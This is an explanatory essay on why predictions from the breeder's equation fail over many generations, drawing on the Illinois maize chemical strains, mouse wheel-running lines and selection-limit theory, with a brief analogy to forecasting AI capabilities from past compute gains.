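# Why predicted responses to optimization fail and what that means for forecasting AI capabilities

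## The breeder's equation and what it holds constant

Selective breeding changes a population by controlling which of its members become parents. A breeder who wants heavier sheep weighs the flock, mates the heaviest animals, and does the same again with their offspring. For most of a century breeders have predicted the gain from each round with one short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

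The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from the additive effects of genes, meaning effects that sum. Walsh and Lynch (2018), in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, find elements of the formula in Karl Pearson's work of 1903 and credit the animal breeder Jay Lush with popularizing it in 1937.

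A breeder predicts the next generation's response by estimating h² from earlier generations, deciding how hard to select, and multiplying the two. Forecasters of AI capabilities do something similar when they measure how much past research and computing power improved performance and then extend the trend. Gains measured under past optimization often mispredict the next gain. Breeding is a good place to study why, because the formula is explicit, some selection records run for decades, and geneticists can often work out which condition stopped holding when a prediction fails.

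### Deriving the prediction

The derivation starts from a plot of offspring against parents. For each pair of parents, take the average of their two trait values (the midparent value) and set it against the value of their offspring. If the points scatter around a straight line, then

offspring = μ + b × (midparent − μ) + e

where μ is the population average, b is the slope of the line, and e is whatever the parents' values do not predict about that particular offspring. Now average over only the pairs that the breeder chose. The left side becomes the average of the next generation. The average of (midparent − μ) is S by definition, and the e terms average out to zero. The next generation therefore differs from μ by bS, so R = bS.

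Under random mating, and if relatives resemble each other only through additive genes, the slope b equals the heritability, h². A parent passes on half its genes, so the covariance between offspring and midparent is half the additive genetic variance, VA. The variance of the average of two unrelated parents is half the total variance, VP. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives VA/VP, which is h². The slope is below one, so the offspring of outstanding parents are on average less outstanding than their parents. This happens because a parent's high value can come from good feeding, or from a lucky combination of genes that it cannot pass on intact.

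Suppose a flock averages 100 on some measure, the chosen parents average 110, and h² is 0.3. Then S is 10, R is 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the next generation should average 103.

Breeders often plan in terms of the fraction of animals they will keep, and for that they use a second form of the equation:

R = i h² σ

Here σ is the phenotypic standard deviation, which measures the spread of the trait, and i is the selection intensity, S divided by σ. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, i can be calculated in advance from the fraction kept. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, gives i as 0.80 for the best half of a population, 1.40 for the best fifth, 2.06 for the best 5 percent and 2.67 for the best 1 percent. If the flock's standard deviation is 10, parents averaging 110 correspond to i = 1, or roughly the best 38 percent. Keeping only the best 5 percent would raise the predicted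 gain from 3 to 6.2. Tightening further to the best 1 percent would mean rejecting four out of five of the remaining candidates but would add only another 1.8, so returns to selection effort diminish even when the genetics stay the same.

Both forms need a value for h². A breeder can estimate it by comparing relatives in an unselected population, or by selecting parents, measuring the response and calculating R/S, the realized heritability. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives an example from the long-running Illinois maize experiment. Oil content averaged 4.78 percent in 1897, the chosen parents averaged 5.2 percent and their offspring 5.1 percent, so the realized heritability was 0.32/0.42, or about 0.76. Because this figure is calculated from one generation's response, it necessarily fits that generation, and only later generations can test it. It also includes the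 effect of anything else that changed the average in the meantime, such as a good summer.

### From one generation to ten

If one generation of selection gains 3, ten generations of the same selection should gain 30, but the forecast of 30 needs assumptions that the forecast of 3 does not. The predicted gain over n generations is n × h² × S, and LibreTexts gives the condition that both h² and S stay constant. In the tenth round, when the flock's average has reached 127, the breeder must still find parents averaging 137, and those parents must still pass on three-tenths of their advantage. If heritability fell by a tenth of its value each generation, the first forecast would still be exactly right, but the ten-generation gain would be about 19.5 instead of 30. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, treats the equation as strictly true for only one generation, because selection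 changes the genetic variance and therefore h², but as generally valid over several generations in practice.

The breeder's equation also assumes that genetic variance stays the same, gene effects add, and the environment does not change. It assumes that selection does not act on other traits related to the one of interest, and that no individual affects another's trait value. Violating most of these assumptions can spoil even a one-generation forecast, and violations have many more chances to occur over ten generations.

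Selection itself reduces the genetic variance. An animal with many favorable genes in one part of the genome can pass the cutoff with fewer elsewhere, so among the selected parents, favorable genes in one place tend to occur with unfavorable genes in another. Their genetic totals therefore vary less than those of random animals, even though no single gene has yet become noticeably more common. Geneticists call this the Bulmer effect, after Michael Bulmer's work in the 1970s. Reproduction reshuffles the genes and removes about half of this association each generation, so the loss of variance levels off after a few rounds of selection. Gomez-Raya, Schaeffer and Burnside also describe this steady state.

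Under Bulmer's equation, in the form that Walsh gives, the flock's h² falls from 0.30 to about 0.27 and its gain per generation from 3.0 to 2.6, with most of the decline in the first two generations. The total gain over ten generations is about 26.5 instead of 30, even if nothing else goes wrong. In *Comparison of theoretical and simulated equilibrium genetic response rates with progeny testing*, Meyer and Smith found that published estimates of the gains possible in dairy cattle were too high, largely because they ignored this temporary loss of variance.

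Over a longer run, the favorable genes do become more common, and the variance can then rise or fall. Reeve (2000), in *Predicting long-term response to selection*, simulated populations of 4,000 individuals with three traits and raised the ideal value of one trait by ten standard deviations. He compared the results with a forecast from a multi-trait version of the breeder's equation that used only information available at the start. Where gene variants had a roughly bell-shaped spread of effects, the forecast was never off by more than 0.3 standard deviations. Where most of the variation came from rare variants of large effect, it was off by as much as 3.7. Those populations changed faster than forecast, and the genetic variance of the selected trait grew sixfold. Populations with only two possible variants of each gene followed the forecast for a shift of five standard deviations but stopped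 short of ten because they had reached their genetic limit. The starting heritability is not enough to determine which of these cases applies. That requires knowing the effects and frequencies of individual genes, information that Walsh and Lynch call "essentially unavailable".

Gene frequencies also change by chance, because each generation carries a finite sample of its parents' genes. This random change is called genetic drift. If each copy of a gene variant adds an amount a to the trait, selection gives the variant an advantage of roughly s = i × a/σ. Drift largely determines whether the variant spreads or disappears when 4Nₑs is far below 1, where Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that contribute to breeding. If each copy adds a hundredth of a standard deviation and i = 1, then s = 0.01. At an effective size of 5, 4Nₑs is 0.2, and the flock can easily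 lose the variant even though it is favorable. At an effective size of 500, 4Nₑs is 20, and selection outweighs drift.

Drift also makes a correct average prediction a weak guide to any one population, such as a breeder's single flock. Frankham, Jones and Barker (1968) selected fruit flies for bristle number over 12 generations, in populations of 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents. The responses agreed well with prediction on average, but individual replicates diverged considerably.

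The assumption of additive effects fails under epistasis, where the effect of one gene depends on which others are present. Selection can favor a good combination of genes, and the next generation will show part of the benefit. But reproduction gradually breaks the combination up, so that part of the gain fades once selection stops. The resemblance between parents and offspring therefore overstates the lasting gain.

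A change in feed or climate moves the average without any genetic change, and a breeder who looks only at S and R cannot tell environmental change from genetic change. Experimenters therefore often keep an unselected control line under the same conditions and measure the response to selection as the difference between the lines.

Selection on other traits is harder to guard against. Walsh and Lynch give an example in which the chosen parents differ in fertility. A population averages 30, five chosen parents average 37, and with h² at 0.3 the predicted gain is 2.1. But the best parent, at 45, leaves one offspring, while the two weakest, at 32 and 33, leave five each. Weighting the parents by their number of offspring lowers S from 7 to 4.7 and the predicted gain to 1.41, so the simple forecast was about 50 percent too high. The breeder could correct this forecast by counting offspring, but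 when selection acts on a trait nobody has measured, there is generally no sign of a problem before the experiment begins.

Effects of one animal on another can reverse the response to selection. In a model of litter size in mice from Walsh's 2023 slides, h² is 0.11 and a maternal effect slightly reduces the litter size of daughters whose mothers had large litters. After one generation of selection for larger litters, the average first falls, and the genetic gain appears only after the maternal effect has worn off. The response can also reverse in animals that live in groups, because a decline in what each animal contributes to its neighbors can outweigh the improvement in its own performance.

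### How accurate the predictions have been

Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues (2020), in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, summarize the experimental literature and caution that its results are inconsistent. Predictions are convincing for a single selected trait over a short period, and at least correct in direction for correlated responses, meaning changes in traits that share genes with the selected one. Selection on several traits at once can give complex and inconsistent results, and in wild populations even single-trait predictions may fail.

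Le Rouzic and colleagues cite Walsh and Lynch and a 1988 review by Sheridan for their favorable verdict on single traits, but Sheridan's review seems to give it only limited support. Thompson and Atkins (1994) report in *Sources of information for estimating heritability from selection experiments* that Sheridan compared heritabilities estimated from relatives with realized heritabilities across animal species and did not find strong agreement. James suggested in 1990 that sampling error was a major cause. Thompson and Atkins add that the two figures need not agree even in theory, because realized heritability is usually estimated over several generations, during which selection, inbreeding and a limited number of parents reduce the genetic variance.

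Their own data show roughly how large the gap was in one large, careful experiment. Over 19 years, breeders selected Scottish Blackface sheep for a long or short cannon bone, a bone of the lower leg, relative to body weight. The divergence between the long and short lines implied a heritability of 0.57, while comparisons among relatives within the lines gave 0.64 to 0.70. A breeder relying on the within-line figures would have expected a gain about 10 to 20 percent too large, an error small enough for most planning. So it is fair to call one-trait predictions "convincing" if that means they get the direction right and the size roughly right.

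For traits close to reproductive success, the prediction errors have a consistent direction. *Are responses to artificial selection for reproductive fitness characters consistently asymmetrical* pooled published experiments that had selected both up and down, and found significant asymmetry in 24 of 30. Realized heritability averaged 0.173 in lines selected for higher fitness and 0.259 in lines selected for lower fitness, so a breeder who used the downward response to predict the upward one would overestimate the gain. Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama, in *Selection Response*, a plant-breeding textbook chapter, ask students to explain why realized gains are always less than predicted gains. Some of Reeve's simulated populations exceeded their predicted gains, so "always" is too strong, but shortfalls do seem to be more common.

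An experiment by Le Rouzic and colleagues shows how badly a prediction for two traits can fail. They selected medaka, a small Japanese fish, for body length at 75 days over six generations, with a Large line, a Small line and a Control line. They bred only from fish that had matured by then, so selection acted on both size and early maturity. Fish in the Large line became longer, with a typical length of 20.95 mm against 19.80 mm in the Control line. The Small line, at 19.63 mm, did not differ statistically from the Control. The genetic correlation between the traits implied that the Large line would mature earlier than the Control and the Small line later, but the opposite happened. Drift, sampling and error in the genetic estimates could not explain the mismatch.

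A further difficulty arises in the wild, where nobody controls which animals breed and observers have to infer why some reproduce more than others. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution*, studied the Soay sheep of Hirta, a Scottish island where researchers have followed individual animals since 1985. Body size is heritable there, and larger sheep survive better and leave more lambs, so the breeder's equation predicts that the sheep will get larger, but they have not. Morrissey and colleagues then estimated directly how strongly the genes for size are associated with breeding success, which requires no assumption about what causes that success. This estimate predicted no increase in size. They conclude that unmeasured factors probably inflate the apparent selection on size. Food would be an obvious candidate, since a well-fed sheep may be both large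 and fertile without passing on either advantage.

### The same question for AI

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports this loss as log-perplexity. A model as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations has a loss of about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens the better-scored behavior. A training intervention is any deliberate change to how developers make the model, such as new data, a different architecture or more RL.

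Loss on unseen text doesn't measure everything that RL adds, so forecasters also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Another common measure is the compute efficiency gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. If a new training method reaches the same loss with half the computation, its compute efficiency gain is 2.

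In the analogy with breeding, capability is the trait, research effort and computation are the selection, and past gain per unit of effort is the heritability. The analogy is loose because no law of inheritance fixes the ratio of gain to effort in AI, but forecasters in both fields make fairly similar assumptions. Suppose a capability score rose by 10 points while developers increased their training computation tenfold. A forecaster who predicts another 10 points for the next tenfold increase assumes that as many useful improvements remain to be found, that they combine as the earlier ones did, and that the other inputs grow at their former pace. The ratio of gain to computation is in effect a realized heritability, and forecasters mostly estimate it as Morrissey and colleagues did for the sheep, by observing a population they do not control. Companies that buy more computation also tend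 to hire more researchers and collect more data, so a forecaster who attributes the whole gain to computation will mispredict the next gain if those inputs stop growing together.

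## Illinois maize: sixty generations of predictions and results

A maize experiment at the University of Illinois provides one of the fullest records of how often extrapolated trends in breeding come true. Breeders there selected the same strains for more than a century, and researchers published forecasts after 10, 28 and 50 generations. *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (Leng, 1961) compared those forecasts with the harvests that followed and tried two further methods on the same data. Most of the forecasts failed, some by overestimating the response to selection and others by underestimating it.

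### How the experiment worked

Cyril Hopkins of the Illinois Agricultural Experiment Station began the experiment in 1896 with 163 ears of a local variety, Burr's White, which averaged 4.70 percent oil and 10.92 percent protein. *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith 1908) gives a commercial reason for each direction of selection. Livestock farmers wanted more protein in their feed, while makers of starch products wanted less. Oil was the most valuable part of the grain by weight, but oily feed gave pigs a soft flesh that export buyers disliked. Hopkins therefore founded four strains (High Protein, Low Protein, High Oil and Low Oil), each from 12 or 24 ears that were high or low in protein or oil.

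Kernels on the same ear have nearly the same composition, although composition varies widely from ear to ear. The breeders could analyze a few rows of kernels and plant the rest of the ear. Each year they planted the chosen ears of a strain in an isolated plot, analyzed ears from the crop and kept the most extreme ones as seed. With minor exceptions in the first nine generations, they kept one in five of the analyzed ears, a selection intensity (i) of 1.4.

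Weather also changed the averages. In the very dry summer of 1901 the kernels filled poorly, and protein rose even in the strain selected for low protein. In the wet summer of 1902 it fell in both protein strains. Smith therefore relied on the difference between the high and low strains, which grew in the same weather each season. The breeders also planted kernels of both strains side by side in the same hills. In 127 of 137 pairs of ears from the 1899 crop, the ear from High Protein seed contained more protein.

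The breeding method changed several times, which makes decades harder to compare. For much of the first 25 years the breeders took seed only from the highest-yielding rows, so they were selecting for both yield and composition. From the tenth year they also removed the tassels, the male flowers, from alternate rows to limit inbreeding. In 1921 they stopped selecting for yield and took two ears from every detasseled row. In *The Mean and Variability as Affected by Continuous Selection for Composition*, Winter (1929) thought that composition would probably have changed faster without the yield rule, though inbreeding might then have weakened the strains too much to continue. From the 29th generation the breeders made crosses within each strain, chose ears by their individual analyses, and analyzed 60 ears per strain instead of 120. In generation 53 they added nitrogen fertilizer.

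### Extending the trend

In the tenth generation, the gap between the high and low strains stopped growing for both oil and protein. Smith thought it would be rash to infer a limit from this. Two years later Edward East, who had worked on the experiment, fitted curves to the data from the ten generations and concluded that all four strains would soon level off.

Three of the four lines kept responding to selection. According to Winter's yearly averages, High Oil gained 2.7 percentage points in the first ten generations and another 2.5 in the next eighteen. The gain per generation had roughly halved, so East was right that progress would slow but wrong that it would stop. Only Low Protein behaved as he expected, fluctuating around 8 percent.

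Leng credits Winter with a second set of forecasts, made after 28 generations: continued rapid gains in High Protein and High Oil, an approaching limit in Low Oil, and little further change in Low Protein. Winter was more guarded, writing that curves fitted to the data could not predict a limit for the two high strains. There was a biological reason to expect a limit in Low Oil. Most of a kernel's oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a plant, and selection for less oil had been shrinking the germ. In the ear with the lowest oil content on record, 0.69 percent, four-fifths of the kernels had no germ.

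By the 50th generation, both protein forecasts had failed. High Protein rose for nearly 40 generations, then stopped and declined slightly. Low Protein barely responded for about 20 generations, began to fall around generation 26, and was down to about 5 percent by generation 50. The fall began just after the breeders dropped the yield rule, so the change of method may have contributed, but there was no strain still on the old method for comparison. High Oil rose as expected. Low Oil fell from about 1.4 to 1.0 percent over 20 generations, which is harder to score. Researchers who reviewed the decline at the time considered it a standstill, but the strain had lost more than a quarter of its remaining oil.

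Those researchers were Woodworth, Jugenheimer and Leng himself. They expected High Oil to keep gaining 0.18 points per generation, Low Protein to keep losing 0.07, and the other two strains to stay where they were. The table compares their forecasts for generation 60 with the observed average of generations 59 to 61.

| Strain | Predicted level (%) | Actual level (%) | Predicted change (points) | Actual change (points) |
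|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Protein | 19.50 | 22.84 | 0 | +3.34 |
| Low Protein | 4.45 | 4.96 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| High Oil | 16.10 | 14.83 | +1.80 | +0.53 |
| Low Oil | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0 | −0.23 |

All four forecasts were wrong. The two strains that had been responding slowed down, and the two that seemed to have stopped began responding again. Across the three sets of forecasts, at least 9 of 12 trend forecasts failed.

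Added nitrogen probably caused the largest miss, in High Protein. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, a review of the experiment's first century, reports that the strain's gain rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points per generation after the breeders added nitrogen in generation 53. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, so the extra supply presumably allowed genes for high protein to show their effect, and breeders could then select them. At the faster rate, eight generations would account for about 2.1 of the 3.34 points. Some of the rest may have been a direct effect of the fertilizer, without any genetic change.

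The forecast also depended on the choice of starting level. High Oil reached 15.36 percent in 1949, the 50th generation, but *Illinois chemical strains* describes that season as exceptionally favorable for oil. The published forecast implies a starting level of 14.3 percent, close to the average of the last three crops. Starting from the 1949 crop alone would have given a forecast of about 17.2 percent for generation 60, but the strain finished below 15.36 percent.

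The High Oil forecast of 0.18 points per generation overstated the gain more than threefold over ten generations but was nearly right over fifty. Extended from 14.3 percent, the trend reaches about 23 percent at generation 100, and the strain reached 22.4 percent in the replicated field trials that Dudley reports. The protein forecasts were still wrong over the longer period. High Protein, forecast to stay at 19.5 percent, reached 26.9 percent by generation 99. The Low Protein trend would have reached less than 2 percent by generation 100, but the strain stopped falling after generation 76, at roughly 4 percent.

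### Applying the selection formula

Leng next tested the second form of the breeder's equation, R = i h² σ. He had no good independent estimates of heritability, so he calculated the realized heritability over each ten generations and used it to predict the response over the next ten. To predict the first ten, he used the response in the first two or three generations.

This procedure has more in common with trend extrapolation than the formula suggests. Realized heritability is R/S, and S is approximately iσ. With i fixed at 1.4, the forecast therefore reduces to roughly this:

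next decade's gain = last decade's gain × (σ now / σ then)

It assumes that the last decade will repeat itself, with an adjustment for any change in the spread of the trait.

Of the 24 predictions, one for each strain and decade, Leng counts 14 significant overestimates, 5 significant underestimates and 5 that were reasonably accurate. His discussion of the individual strains supports only four accurate predictions, three for High Oil and one for Low Protein. If extended, the Low Oil predictions from the first three decades would have reached zero oil content within another 10 to 20 generations.

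The adjustment for spread seems to have made some of the overestimates worse. Winter had found that the standard deviation of oil content in High Oil rose by about half over 28 generations, from 0.41 to 0.61 points. He suspected that a larger germ gave weather and soil more material to act on. If so, σ grew without a matching increase in inherited variation, and the formula would overshoot unless the forecaster also lowered h². Leng similarly concluded that the standard deviations indicated more potential for response than the strains had. With the higher heritabilities found in other studies of oil in maize, between 0.50 and 0.75, every High Oil prediction would have been a gross overestimate.

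Forecasting ten generations at a time was a severe test of a one-generation formula. Leng's heritability estimates were also rough because they came from yearly averages affected by weather. Researchers later made a better estimate of the genetic variance by comparing relatives in generation 65. According to Dudley, the gain this estimate predicted for one round of selection was similar in all four strains to their average gain over the previous 65 generations. That agreement is encouraging, but since the prediction was compared with past gains, it provides little evidence of how well the method would have forecast the next decade.

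### Splitting oil content into parts

Leng had more success when he divided oil content into components. A kernel's oil content is the germ's share of the kernel's weight multiplied by the germ's oil content, plus a little oil from elsewhere in the kernel. Chemists had measured these components at the start of the experiment and in generations 6 and 40. Leng calculated how fast each had changed between generations 6 and 40 and extended both rates by 20 generations.

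| Strain and component | Generation 6 (%) | Generation 40 (%) | Change per generation (points) | Projected, generation 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Oil: oil in the germ | 42.0 | 47.0 | +0.15 | 50.0 |
| High Oil: germ as share of kernel | 14.0 | 21.5 | +0.22 | 26.0 |
| Low Oil: oil in the germ | 30.0 | 15.0 | −0.44 | 6.2 |
| Low Oil: germ as share of kernel | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.01 | 7.3 |

For High Oil, a germ that makes up 26 percent of the kernel and is half oil contributes 0.26 × 50 = 13.0 percent. Leng assumed the oil outside the germ would stay at its generation 40 level of 1.9 percent, for a total of 14.9 percent. The actual figure was 14.8 percent, while the selection formula had given 17.2. For Low Oil, the germ contributes 0.073 × 6.2 = 0.45 percent and the rest of the kernel 0.20, for a total of 0.65 percent. The actual figure was 0.77 percent, while the formula had given 1.20.

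These results are impressive, but the evidence is limited. Leng made the calculation for only two strains, and he made it after generation 60, when he already knew the outcome. He found no comparable way to divide protein content, so he could not apply the method to the strain with the most surprising result.

A straight line through Leng's figures for total oil content in generations 6 and 40 gives about 15.2 percent for High Oil at generation 60, which is almost as accurate as the component forecast. Much of the improvement over the formula therefore came from using 34 generations of data instead of ten. The component forecast also assumed that oil outside the germ would stay constant, although in High Oil it had risen from about half a percent to 1.9 percent. If Leng had extended that trend too, he would have forecast about 15.7 percent. For Low Oil, the straight line gives only 0.3 percent,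 so the component forecast was clearly better, but about two-thirds of its advantage came from holding oil outside the germ constant.

The components were more useful for showing which part of the kernel was still changing and what might stop it. In Low Oil, the germ had reached its minimum size by the sixth generation, and nearly all later progress came from reducing the oil inside it. Germs seemed able to survive with 4 to 5 percent oil, so Leng expected total oil to fall to 0.4 or 0.5 percent, or lower, before selection reached a limit, which he thought would take at least another 10 to 20 years. In High Oil, he expected the germ's oil content to level off near 50 percent, based on a comparison with sunflowers and soybeans, while the germ kept getting larger. That would add about one percentage point of total oil every ten generations, with a limit probably above 25 percent.

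Leng's forecasts can be checked against later results. Low Oil made no progress after generation 76, about 15 generations after his last data, so his timing was good. His predicted level is harder to confirm because, according to a textbook figure from Macmillan, breeders ended selection in this strain when the oil content was too close to zero to measure accurately. High Oil gained much more than he predicted. A gain of one percentage point every ten generations from 14.8 percent would have given 18.8 percent at generation 100, compared with 22.4 percent in the field trials. Leng meant his estimate to be cautious, but over that period it was less accurate than the simple trend line he had rejected.

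### Past one hundred generations

By 2005 High Oil had gone through 106 generations of selection and High Protein through 105. Dudley's review finds that the two low strains had reached limits but the two high strains had not. Realized heritability in both oil strains fell from 0.50 over the first nine generations to 0.08 over generations 59 to 88.

If the selection differential had stayed constant, that decline in heritability would have reduced the response by 84 percent. The gain in High Oil fell by only about a quarter, from 0.22 points per generation in the first nine generations to 0.16 in generations 59 to 100. Dividing each gain by the corresponding heritability shows that the selection differential rose from about 0.44 points to about 2, which made up the difference. The ears had become much more variable, so the best fifth were further above the average, even though they passed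 on a smaller share of their advantage. A forecaster who had correctly predicted only the fall in heritability would have badly underestimated the gain. In Low Oil, heritability was the same, but the ears had little room left to differ, and the response was indistinguishable from zero.

A strain can stop responding to selection because it has run out of genetic variation, or for reasons that leave the variation in place. To find out which applied, the breeders began selecting part of each strain in the opposite direction in 1948, after 48 generations. Woodworth and Leng give the composition of the first seed lots in *Illinois chemical strains*. In High Protein, the seed for continued selection averaged 21.20 percent protein and the seed for reverse selection averaged 16.63 percent. Their crops averaged 19.14 and 18.20 percent. The difference fell from 4.57 points between the parents to 0.94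 between the offspring, which gives a realized heritability of about 0.2. The same calculation gives nearly 0.3 for High Oil. The crops being compared grew in the same season, so weather is unlikely to explain the differences between them, but one generation gives only a rough estimate of heritability.

The result matters most for High Protein, which had not advanced for about ten generations. The strain still had enough inherited variation for reverse selection to lower its protein content, which rose again over the next decade under the original selection. The low strains barely changed in the first generation of reverse selection but responded later. After seven generations of reverse selection in High Oil, the breeders selected some of those plants for high oil again, and the oil content of that strain also rose. Trials at generation 100 showed continued progress in all of these lines.

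So much remaining variation is surprising in strains with so few parents. Winter found that by generation 28 each strain descended, through its seed parents, from just one of the original ears. By generation 70 the inbreeding coefficient, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was above 0.8 in every strain. Even so, researchers found no significant change in the genetic variance of High Oil or High Protein between generations 69 and 98.

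Dudley's main explanation is that many genes affect each trait and that the variants for high oil or protein were uncommon in Burr's White. An estimate from generation 76 put the number of genes for oil at 54 and the average starting frequency of the high-oil variants at 0.25. At that frequency, an average plant in the original population carries 27 of the 108 possible high-oil copies, and a plant with 60 would practically never occur in a sample of 163 ears. Selection over many generations can produce such a plant, which is how a strain can move far outside the original range. If the genes have equal effects, a starting frequency of 0.25 also leaves three times as much room to move up as down, which fits the fact that only the low strains reached limits.

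But the estimate could not have served as a forecast, because researchers calculate it partly from the progress already made. As the high strains kept advancing, the estimated number of genes rose to 69 for oil and from 122 to 173 for protein.

Gene-mapping studies provide more independent evidence. Researchers crossed the high strains with the low ones, bred 500 lines from each cross, and looked for genome regions associated with differences in composition. They found more than 50 regions that affect oil and 41 to 50 that affect protein. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, no region accounted for more than 2 percent of the difference in oil. Dudley cautions that the number a study detects depends heavily on how many lines and genetic markers it uses, so these counts are probably too low.

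Linkage, the tendency of neighboring genes to be inherited together, also affects the response to selection. Selection had gathered variants for high oil into blocks in one strain and variants for low oil into blocks in the other. When researchers let the offspring of the crosses mate at random for several generations, reshuffling broke up some of the blocks and the genetic variance for protein fell, as theory predicts. Reshuffling can also bring together favorable variants that had been on different copies of a chromosome. This takes many generations, so it can spread the response over a long period.

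Epistasis may also help explain the long response. Offspring of High Oil and Low Oil plants contain less oil than the average of their parents, which would not happen if gene effects were purely additive. Dudley (2008), in *Epistatic Interactions in Crosses of Illinois High Oil × Illinois Low Oil*, found more interactions between markers than chance would explain, but concluded only that epistasis "could contribute" to the response. Walsh has argued that new mutations are also needed to explain it. Dudley accepts that mutations probably helped, but thinks they may have mattered less than the other causes and may be impossible to distinguish from variation that epistasis released.

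## Running mice and fruit flies: plateaus and late accelerations

The Illinois breeders ran one strain for each direction of selection, so they could not tell whether a plateau was inevitable or an accident of that strain. Geneticists working with mice and fruit flies can apply the same selection to several lines at once, which lets them test the theory of selection limits and see how similarly the lines respond.

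### Why a response should stop

Selection makes favorable gene variants more common until they reach fixation, when no other variant of the gene remains in the population. Once every favorable variant is fixed, selection has no variation left to act on. In a small population, random drift also fixes some unfavorable variants, which permanently removes the better alternatives. Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, calculated how far selection should change a population before these two processes use up its variation.

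In the simplest case, many additive genes affect the trait and selection on each one is weak. Drift then removes a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) of the additive variance each generation, where Nₑ is the effective population size, and the response shrinks in proportion. If the first generation gains R₀, the total is the sum of a shrinking series:

R₀ + R₀(1 − 1/(2Nₑ)) + R₀(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))² + … = 2NₑR₀

Half of this total should occur within about 1.4Nₑ generations. The flock in the earlier examples gains 3 in its first generation. If its effective size is 20, its limit is 2 × 20 × 3 = 120 above the starting average, and it should have gained about 60 after 28 generations. The breeder's equation with constant heritability predicts a gain of 84 by then, and no limit.

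Harder selection speeds up early progress but lowers the limit, because having fewer parents increases drift. In this model the limit is proportional to Nₑ × i. If a breeder measures 100 animals and the effective size Nₑ equals the number of parents, keeping the best half gives i = 0.80 and Nₑ × i = 40. Keeping the best fifth gives i = 1.40 and Nₑ × i = 28, so the first generation gains 75 percent more but the limit is 30 percent lower.

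The multiple of 2Nₑ applies only to additive genes under weak selection. A rare recessive variant contributes almost nothing at first, because it affects the trait only in animals with two copies. Under Robertson's formula, a recessive variant that starts at a frequency of 5 percent eventually adds seven times as much, relative to its first-generation effect, as an additive one. Robertson also notes that when Nₑ × i is large, a population with a few genes of large effect reaches its limit sooner than one with many genes of small effect. As in Reeve's simulations, one cannot tell the two kinds of population apart by their starting variance.

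The theory has worked fairly well as a rough guide. *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait*, from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, compiles a range of experiments in which the responses after 50 generations lie just below Robertson's prediction.

New mutations let a population keep gaining slowly after it would otherwise have reached its limit. According to Le Rouzic, Houle and Hansen (2011), in *A modelling framework for the analysis of artificial-selection time series*, mutation typically raises additive variance each generation by 0.01 to 1 percent of the phenotypic variance. Additive variance stops falling when mutation adds as much as drift removes, which happens at 2Nₑ times the amount added per generation. If mutation adds 0.1 percent in the flock with an effective size of 20, additive variance settles at about 4 percent of the phenotypic variance, a heritability of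 0.04. The flock then keeps gaining about 0.4 per generation, compared with 3 at the start. A flock five times as large would keep gaining roughly five times as much.

This variance builds up slowly, and in the Cold Spring Harbor comparison, allowing for mutation makes little difference over 50 generations. Hill (1982) found in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations* that the eventual rate of response depends on the total variance that mutations add. If that variance comes mostly from a few mutations of large effect, the early response is faster on average and varies more between populations.

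### Mice bred for running

In one experiment, geneticists bred four lines of house mice for voluntary running and kept four unselected control lines. Each line began with 10 males and 10 females. Young adults had access to a wheel for six days, and in the selected lines the breeders chose as parents the mice within each family that averaged the most revolutions on days five and six. *Limits to Behavioral Evolution* (Careau, Wolak and colleagues, 2013) analyzed the records of 17,988 mice over 31 generations. The selected lines reached about 2.5 to 3 times as many revolutions a day as the controls and then stopped improving, although selection continued.

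Careau and colleagues estimated when each line plateaued by plotting its cumulative response against its cumulative selection differential and fitting a sloping segment followed by a flat one.

| Selected line | Generation when response stopped | Lead over controls at plateau (revolutions per day) | Realized heritability before plateau | Realized heritability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR3 | 17 | 6,389 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
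| HR6 | 18 | 8,353 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| HR7 | 21 | 7,047 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| HR8 | 25 | 7,173 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The plateau in HR8 is doubtful, because a single straight line fits its record about as well.

All four lines stopped advancing much earlier than Robertson's theory implies. The mice's rate of inbreeding corresponds to an effective population size of about 33, so the limit should have been about 66 times the first generation's response, with half of it still to come at generation 46. Instead the lines advanced fairly steadily and stopped after 17 to 25 generations' worth of gain. Robertson had suggested that when a response stops this early, selection has probably fixed most of the favorable variants, which should have left the mice with little additive variance.

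The selected lines still had considerable heritable variation after running plateaued. Heritability estimated from relatives was 0.13 over the first ten generations, when running was increasing quickly, and 0.14 after the plateau. Additive variance was about half that of the control lines in the early period and about 40 percent lower in the later one, though the later difference was not statistically significant. Over the first ten generations, additive variance in the selected lines was 32 percent lower than in the founding population, which is close to what theory predicts. The Bulmer effect should remove 20 percent and inbreeding another 13 percent of what remains, for a total loss of about 30 percent. A breeder who had measured heritability among relatives at generation 25 and put it into the breeder's equation would have wrongly forecast further gains.

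Selection could have stalled if the best runners left fewer offspring, but Careau and colleagues found little sign of this. Litter size did not fall significantly in any selected line, and running had no negative genetic association with litter size. Weighting the parents by their number of offspring, which is Walsh and Lynch's correction for fertility, barely changed the selection differential. The differential shrank over the generations but remained well above zero after the plateau. These tests would miss natural selection that acted through something other than litter size, so they make this explanation unlikely but don't rule it out.

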